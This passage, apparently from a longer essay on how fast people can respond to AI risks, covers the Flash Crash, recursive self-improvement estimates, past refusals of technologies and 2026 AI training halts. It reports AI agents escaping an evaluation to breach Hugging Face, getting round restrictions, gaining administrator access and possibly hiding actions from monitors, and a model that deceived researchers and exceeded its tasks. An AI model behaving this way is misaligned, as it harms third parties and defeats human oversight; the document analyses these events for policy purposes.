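The harm from a slow response depends on how fast the problem grows. If the problem doubles every *T* months and people take *D* months to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before they do. With a doubling time of 4 months and a delay of 24 months, it doubles six times, growing 64-fold.

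| Delay before people respond | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.06 times | 1.03 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4 times | 2 times |

Halving the delay would cut the 64 to 8, and so would halving the speed of growth, because only the ratio of the delay to the doubling time matters.

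In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Illinois passed its law on advanced AI in July 2026, but its main duties start in January 2028, about 18 months later. If that rate held, the length of task would grow about 23-fold in that time. The law doesn't necessarily become outdated at the same rate. A rule that names a fixed level of capability may be badly out of date by then, but a rule that makes companies assess whatever they have built will age much better.

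People can also make up for a delay by starting early. If they need two years to respond and the problem doubles every four months, they have to start when it is 1/64 of the largest size they can tolerate. The problem may look harmless at that size, so they would have to act on a forecast.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and companies may develop new AI faster than people developed earlier technologies. AI may also speed up other inventions, such as weapons, and the changes in society that follow. In each case, people have less time to notice a problem and choose a response. AI Impacts also lists objections. The best is probably that AI will speed up the detection of problems and the response to them, so the time needed for both could fall along with the time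 available. Financial markets have already had to try speeding up detection and response.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones US share index suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss to close 348 points down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained the crash.

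Prices were already unstable that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the passage from the findings that LSE Blogs quotes, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

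This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers. But the buyers included fast trading programs that resold the contracts almost immediately, often to each other. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the fund's program would try to sell 900 in the next. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared.

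By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to results quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Investors selling permanently had sold more than 80,000 in total, while those buying to keep had bought only about 50,000. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back, and the price began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. So the pause helped to end the fall even though the fund's program, which had contributed to it, kept selling until 2:51.

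Five seconds is too short for people to discuss anything. The regulators thought a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The price might have been close to its lowest point anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the pause is a plausible cause, because pausing interrupts a loop in which each program reacts to the others.

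The pause also worked before anyone knew what had caused the crash. To stop trading, the exchange didn't have to know about the mutual fund or about Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the market, partly through thousands of orders he had placed just before the crash.

People still had to choose the right trigger in advance. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the crash set off none of the existing market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new circuit breaker for individual shares, which stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later concluded that the five-second pause had worked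 well but might be too short after major news. Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference site, says the new rules proved inadequate in another crash in August 2015.

Markets are unusually well suited to brief pauses because an exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once and track the price continuously, and a price that falls too far can recover within minutes. Pausing an AI agent for five seconds after it has stolen a password, however, does not undo the theft.

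### Five days to find the attacker

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how fast people could respond to AI agents. The agents had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking ability. The blogger Dubach relays Hugging Face's timeline, in which the agents' first recovered action came on 9 July, they entered the company's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and that OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

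Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At a minute per event, a person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to review them all, but the company used AI instead. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own computers. This supports the objection that AI can speed up the response too, although here the defenders' tools had restrictions that the attackers' didn't.

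The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Human reaction time explains only a small part of OpenAI's delay. The agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. OpenAI was like Wiener's patient with ataxia, because it could have stopped the tests at any time but didn't have the relevant information in the right place. Speed mattered more after that, when the agents got round the new restrictions on 8 July, the same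 day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system.

Most of this history comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore didn't cover the weeks when OpenAI missed the warnings.

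In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls such incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". The opposing reading is that people found the attack and stopped it. Hugging Face blocked the agents two days after they entered its main systems, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of its alert.

Both readings are partly right because they concern different goals. By Chin and colleagues' definition, OpenAI temporarily lost control with respect to one goal, keeping its agents inside the test, but it could still shut them down.

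But the calmer reading depends on some luck. The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test, and agents trying to cause damage could have done more with the same access. Hugging Face stopped them only in its own systems. They kept working inside OpenAI's for another six days and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which would be the equivalent of the five-second pause.

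### When each improvement helps to make the next

In the Flash Crash and at Hugging Face, the machines acted quickly, but their abilities stayed roughly the same. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so their abilities could grow quickly too. That would leave less time on the first of Russell's two clocks.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better machine. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

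"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose researchers improve an AI system by one point, and the improved system then helps them to gain another *r* points. That gain leads to a further one of *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the original gain. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

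| *r* | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

After ten gains, the total for the loop that will run away is only about two and a half times the total for the loop that will stop at 10. People may struggle to tell them apart while there is still plenty of time to act, especially if *r* is changing.

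Even if the total has no limit, an explosion requires the gains to come faster or get larger. If *r* is 1 and each gain takes a year, the system just keeps improving by one point a year. If the first gain took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years, by the same formula. Real gains can't keep speeding up like that, because experiments take time and computing power.

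### Is the loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the real loop into three links to estimate its strength. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if companies add no more people or chips.

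They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort improves algorithms by 1% in the long run, because both have been roughly tripling every year. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive, because a gain of 0.065 points would raise productivity by about 1%.

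Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI is that useful by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives a strength of about 0.56, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

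The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high, which makes their conclusion safer. But the conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times. The table starts at 2.5 times, the estimate for the largest models from the study that produced the 1.5 figure, and assumes that research effort still triples every year.

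| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Strength if it makes them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only one combination of the highest estimates is above 1, but it uses figures that researchers have proposed. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would keep the loop below 1 in every row. The calculation also leaves out a second loop that could push the total higher, in which better AI earns more revenue and that revenue buys more chips.

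Even a loop above 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. However cheap that step becomes, the total can't fall below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step. They think AI may advance faster in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that requires judgement. Research could also run short of computing power or good data.

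### What the companies measured in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported and hard to check, since Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind it.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes, as well as on the share AI does. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the time it used to, and research would go about 35% faster. Research would go much faster than that only if AI also sped up the work that people still led.

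Anthropic has set itself a threshold for speed at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said its models hadn't reached this point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In November, it estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR was confident that extra computing power for training didn't explain this, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

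If the earlier pace is 1, the increase is 0.9 and AI's part of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. But METR's range for the total runs from 1.3 to 3, so the company may have already passed the threshold or may still be some way short of it. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training without people.

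Salvaggio is sceptical of these findings, noting that Anthropic commissioned the study, removed the most useful evidence from the public version, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might well pay more for a company whose AI is improving itself. But METR's estimate casts some doubt on what Anthropic said in August, and a company that reaches its own danger threshold has to take expensive precautions. The conflict of interest is a good reason to publish the evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

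Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the loop is a runaway one. The formula also applies to the pace of progress. If the loop adds half of the current pace (*r* = 0.5), the pace doubles and then stays there. But a doubling could also be an early sign that *r* is rising past 1. To tell the two apart, METR would have to measure whether the pace keeps rising, and one year of faster progress isn't enough for that.

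Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks the doubling understates AI's effect on research work. AI speeds up this work but doesn't directly supply chips or data, so it must have sped up the work far more than twofold to double overall progress. This is a good argument that AI is already very useful to researchers, but a weaker argument for runaway progress, because returns to research work may diminish. If progress grows with the square root of research work, for example, doubling progress takes four times as much work and quadrupling it takes sixteen times as much, which would weaken the feedback loop.

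OpenAI's own figures in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) also show rapid but uneven progress. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

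*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys studies of systems that improve themselves. In limited settings, some of these systems have kept useful changes and even got better at making further ones, but the studies don't yet establish reliably accelerating improvement. The published studies may lag behind what companies have built privately. A September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others reported tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that last months.

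### Could there be a circuit breaker for AI research?

Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time it makes two years' worth of progress in one year. Because it set this threshold in advance, it doesn't have to start discussing what to do after the pace has doubled.

But the price on an exchange is known at every moment, while METR needed 11 weeks to estimate the pace of research, and its estimate was a wide range. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% in 11 weeks. Companies could reduce this delay by measuring the pace continuously. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish such measurements. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check them.

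Governments could also slow the loop by requiring the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed before a new model helps to develop its successors. This rule would slow companies down most when they were moving fastest, because a three-month wait would add 25% to the development time of a generation of models that takes a year, but would double the time for one that takes three months.

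## Technologies that people refused, delayed or withdrew

A compulsory wait before using a new AI model will work only if companies and governments accept it despite strong reasons not to. Butler in 1863 and Ellul in 1954 both thought people could no longer turn technology back, but they wrote before most of the evidence existed. Since 1954, people have refused some valuable technologies, delayed others, and withdrawn a few that they already depended on, though many people doubt that such restraint lasts.

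### Three expensive refusals

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone seems to have had a large incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. AI Impacts is most interested in cases where people held back because of harm that wouldn't soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three of these.

The first is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Even 1% of the benefits would be at least enough for a country to pay for the whole programme. But climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo, and activist groups have stopped experiments needed before it could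 be used. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Outdoor experiments were harder to restart. Harvard researchers postponed a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after local and environmental groups objected, and they abandoned the project in 2024.

But the trillions are an estimate for the middle of the century. Warming isn't yet expensive enough to make geoengineering very tempting, so the hardest part of this test is still to come.

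Governments have had strong reasons to want nuclear power for much longer. AI Impacts estimates that a country that refuses it may lose $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, since other fuels cost more or pollute the air. Italy banned it after a referendum in 1987. The United States never banned it, but safety rules made plants there about ten times as expensive to build. Path dependence can strengthen the refusal of a technology as well as its use. Reactors got cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Once companies built fewer of them, they stopped learning how to build them cheaply, and the high costs then discouraged further building.

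In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, and it estimates the loss from not using them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Ethics boards were the main obstacle. A board gets blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for deaths caused by a delay. The refusal was never total, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

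The temptation was smaller than these sums suggest. Pfizer and Moderna would have saved many lives by finishing their vaccines two months earlier, but they might not have sold many more doses. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because the decision-makers may have been giving up something closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, though that is still a lot of money.

Some of the refusals were probably mistakes. AI Impacts thinks the public is badly wrong to support the present rules on nuclear safety, and a country that closes its reactors out of fear and then burns more coal may end up with a less healthy population. So the cases show that people can refuse a technology, but not that they refuse the right ones.

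### How many cases are there?

Maas has been compiling a longer list. When he described it online, it had about 160 candidate cases, and he said many still needed a lot of analysis. Some appear in his *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which describes how governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" that three countries had considered as a weapon, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

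Maas warns that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that armies built more than the ones that were given up. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, since governments would otherwise have raced to build it. This is true in some cases, but in others the technology was abandoned because of a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments.

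It's also easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that people refused a technology when something else held it back. Maas's list of delays includes the flying shuttle, which weavers could have used thousands of years before its invention in 1733. It came late because nobody had thought of it. He also says that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. That may have mattered a little, but the batteries of the time were heavy and didn't take drivers very far.

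Japan's supposed rejection of guns is the most famous doubtful case. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described this as a deliberate return to the sword. Later historians, including David Howell, object that the shoguns restricted guns but never abolished them. Lords kept their arsenals, and farmers used guns to protect their crops from wild boar. Japan was also at peace for most of the period, so its rulers had little reason to want better guns.

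Even a perfect list of refusals wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failures. Suppose 40 of the 160 cases turn out to be genuine. The success rate would be 40% if people had tried and failed to stop 60 other technologies, but only 4% if they had failed to stop 960. One clear exception is enough to disprove the claim that strong incentives always win, so a few well-understood cases are more useful than a long list.

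### Giving up CFCs

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928 because the refrigerants of the time tended to be poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1980s, world production was about a million tonnes a year.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

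The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, since customers had no reason to pay more for them. In 1985, British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had disappeared.

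In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened it. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries did so by 2010 with money from a shared fund.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with both problems in the AI race games. It came into force only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Eventually every country did.

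Scientists can check whether the Montreal Protocol is working by measuring the air. In 2018, they noticed that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than it should have been. They traced a large share of the excess emissions to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol covers, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

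The phase-out of CFCs clearly reversed an established dependence, and it was possible partly because it was gradual. The Montreal Protocol limited production rather than use, so people could keep an old refrigerator until it wore out. Asthma patients went on using CFC inhalers until drug companies had replaced them.

In 1987, good replacements for many uses of CFCs weren't ready to sell. Companies developed them quickly once they knew that governments would restrict CFCs, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Whether a technology has substitutes can therefore depend on whether people have already decided to give it up, which makes the determinist objection that CFCs had substitutes less convincing.

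A more serious limitation is that governments had little to lose. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that giving up CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if other countries did nothing, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Giving up CFCs also didn't weaken a country militarily, so the treaty overcame a strong commercial incentive but didn't have to overcome a military one.

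### Cloning: refused before use

In February 1997, the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. People immediately realized that someone might try to clone a human. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature the following January, and dozens of countries passed laws of their own.

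The refusal to clone people isn't backed by law everywhere. A proposed worldwide treaty failed because governments couldn't agree on whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. In 2002, a company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. Still, as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being in nearly thirty years.

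Technical difficulty partly explains why people refused human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only live lamb from 277 cloning attempts, and a doctor who tried the method on people could expect many miscarriages and sick babies. But researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can work in primates, and companies sell cloned dogs and cats. These successes suggest that people refused human cloning mainly for moral reasons and because of the danger to the child.

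Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning appears to be a counterexample to their theory, but answer that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against it. They are right about governments, since a country that cloned its best scientists would wait more than twenty years for the results. But a doctor who produced the first clone could have become famous in nine months, and some clients would have paid well. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui gave in to a similar temptation, announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. So social disapproval and the threat of punishment seem to deter most people, but one person was enough to break the rule on gene editing.

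### Are nuclear weapons the true test?

Barnett and colleagues think the real test is whether people can resist a technology that has no substitute. No ordinary bomb can replace a nuclear one, so many countries built nuclear weapons and kept them despite efforts to limit their spread. They also mention Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

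The British ban and the encryption rules were attempts to keep a valued technology from other people. Britain went on using its own machines, and the US government went on using encryption, so neither case is really an example of restraint. Their failure shows that knowledge spreads despite such controls, which is a problem for any country that hopes to stop AI by itself. But we can learn little from it about whether people who are tempted by a technology can agree to do without it.

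Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the result is mixed. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Maas counts programmes in 31 to 38 countries, including some that governments only considered, and says most of them ended. Since nine countries still have weapons, 71% to 76% of the programmes left no lasting arsenal.

Some of these countries, such as West Germany and South Korea, could rely partly on American weapons for protection. Sweden, which had no such alliance, ran a serious weapons programme after the Second World War but gave it up in the 1960s, partly because of the cost and public opposition. Countries did not build the bomb just because they had the technical ability.

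Giving up a finished arsenal has been much rarer. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It did so around 1990, when it faced fewer threats and its government was about to change. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned Soviet weapons that they had inherited but couldn't fully control. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their warheads, and the world total has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but neither has come close to giving them all up.

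Barnett and colleagues are therefore right if they mean that someone will develop an overwhelmingly powerful weapon and keep it, but not if they mean that every country able to build one will do so. Japan and Germany have done very well without nuclear weapons. But AI might strengthen economies as well as armies, so countries could find it harder to go without.

### Where AI fits

The table compares these cases with the development of the most advanced AI. The ratings are rough, and people involved in the same case often had different incentives.

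| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | Substitutes | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Strong for producers, weak for governments | Few at first, many later | A few dozen producers, then every country | Good | Since 1987 |
| Human cloning | Weak for countries, stronger for a few doctors | Other fertility treatments | Any capable laboratory | Poor | Since 1997 |
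| Geoengineering | Very large by mid-century, but shared by everyone | Lower emissions | Any country with a few billion dollars | Good at full scale | Since 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, wind and others | One government at a time | Very good | Since 1987 in Italy |
| Challenge trials | Very large, but mostly not for drug companies | Ordinary trials | Ethics boards and drug companies | Good | Since 1974, with exceptions |
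| Nuclear weapons | Very strong | An ally's weapons, for some | Every country able to build them | Fairly good with inspectors | Since about 1970 for most countries, never for nine |
| Most advanced AI | Very strong and quick | Older AI models, for many uses | A handful of companies, with others close behind | Poor | Weeks |

The incentive to build AI is closest in strength to the incentive to build nuclear weapons, and in most other respects AI looks harder to restrain. AI Impacts notes that the construction of a nuclear power plant can be detected early, while a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine. AI companies can also sell a product at every step of development, and Maas adds that past refusals were easier when a technology needed a long and uncertain period of development with nothing to sell along the way.

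Limits on AI may also have to be more complete than limits on other technologies. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants has about half as much nuclear waste to worry about, but AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, an agreement that worked only as well as the one on nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have, wouldn't be enough.

More encouragingly, few companies can train the most advanced models today, so an agreement would need few members at first. Those companies also wouldn't have to give up AI as a whole. A company that holds back its newest model can still sell the previous one, which probably makes short delays much easier to bear.

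### The AI halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed some of its work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped some research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release.

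Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training runs were still on hold but smaller ones were continuing. The company later said it had restarted its largest run on 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, not just as a reaction to the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also said it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

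The second pause was broader and shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that training and testing now take place offline, and that the company had its strongest models look for ways out, some of which they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses.

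Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

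In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the earlier model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. These faults are dangerous, but customers also wouldn't want to pay for a model that had them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back.

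Anthropic's first halts were narrower. After disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, it suspended external cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks and internal ones briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The external tests had resumed by 31 August. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic also found problems in more than 10% of its training exercises, including some that a model could cheat at. It paused some of the riskier exercises for several weeks. Most were running again by the end of August, but others were still waiting for human review or further changes.

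On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next AI model by six weeks, from November to January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects.

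In early December, OpenAI was therefore training its most advanced models again and selling a successor to the one it had shelved. Anthropic's next pretraining run was still on hold, but the company had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before it announced the delay.

### What a short halt costs

These halts show that an AI company can stop briefly despite competition. OpenAI stopped its most important training twice in a few months and was still one of the leading companies afterwards. Evidently its managers had the authority to stop the work and its engineers had the means.

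But most of the halts aren't good examples of what AI Impacts calls a resisted temptation, because the companies were partly protecting themselves. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. Anthropic's delay until January is a better example. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident or concern prompted it. Even so, the company benefits if customers and investors believe it is careful.

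The halts were also short compared with companies' leads over their rivals. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, an 11-day pause gives up at most 12% of that lead, and a six-week delay gives up nearly half. A six-month pause would put the company three months behind unless the rival paused too, and no company has yet accepted a setback that large.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't hold that belief, and none of the halts tested his promise, because each time the company expected to resume once it had improved its safeguards.

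The phase-out of CFCs also began with a partial measure, when the United States banned them in most spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol. But that ban applied to every company in the country and lasted longer than a few weeks.
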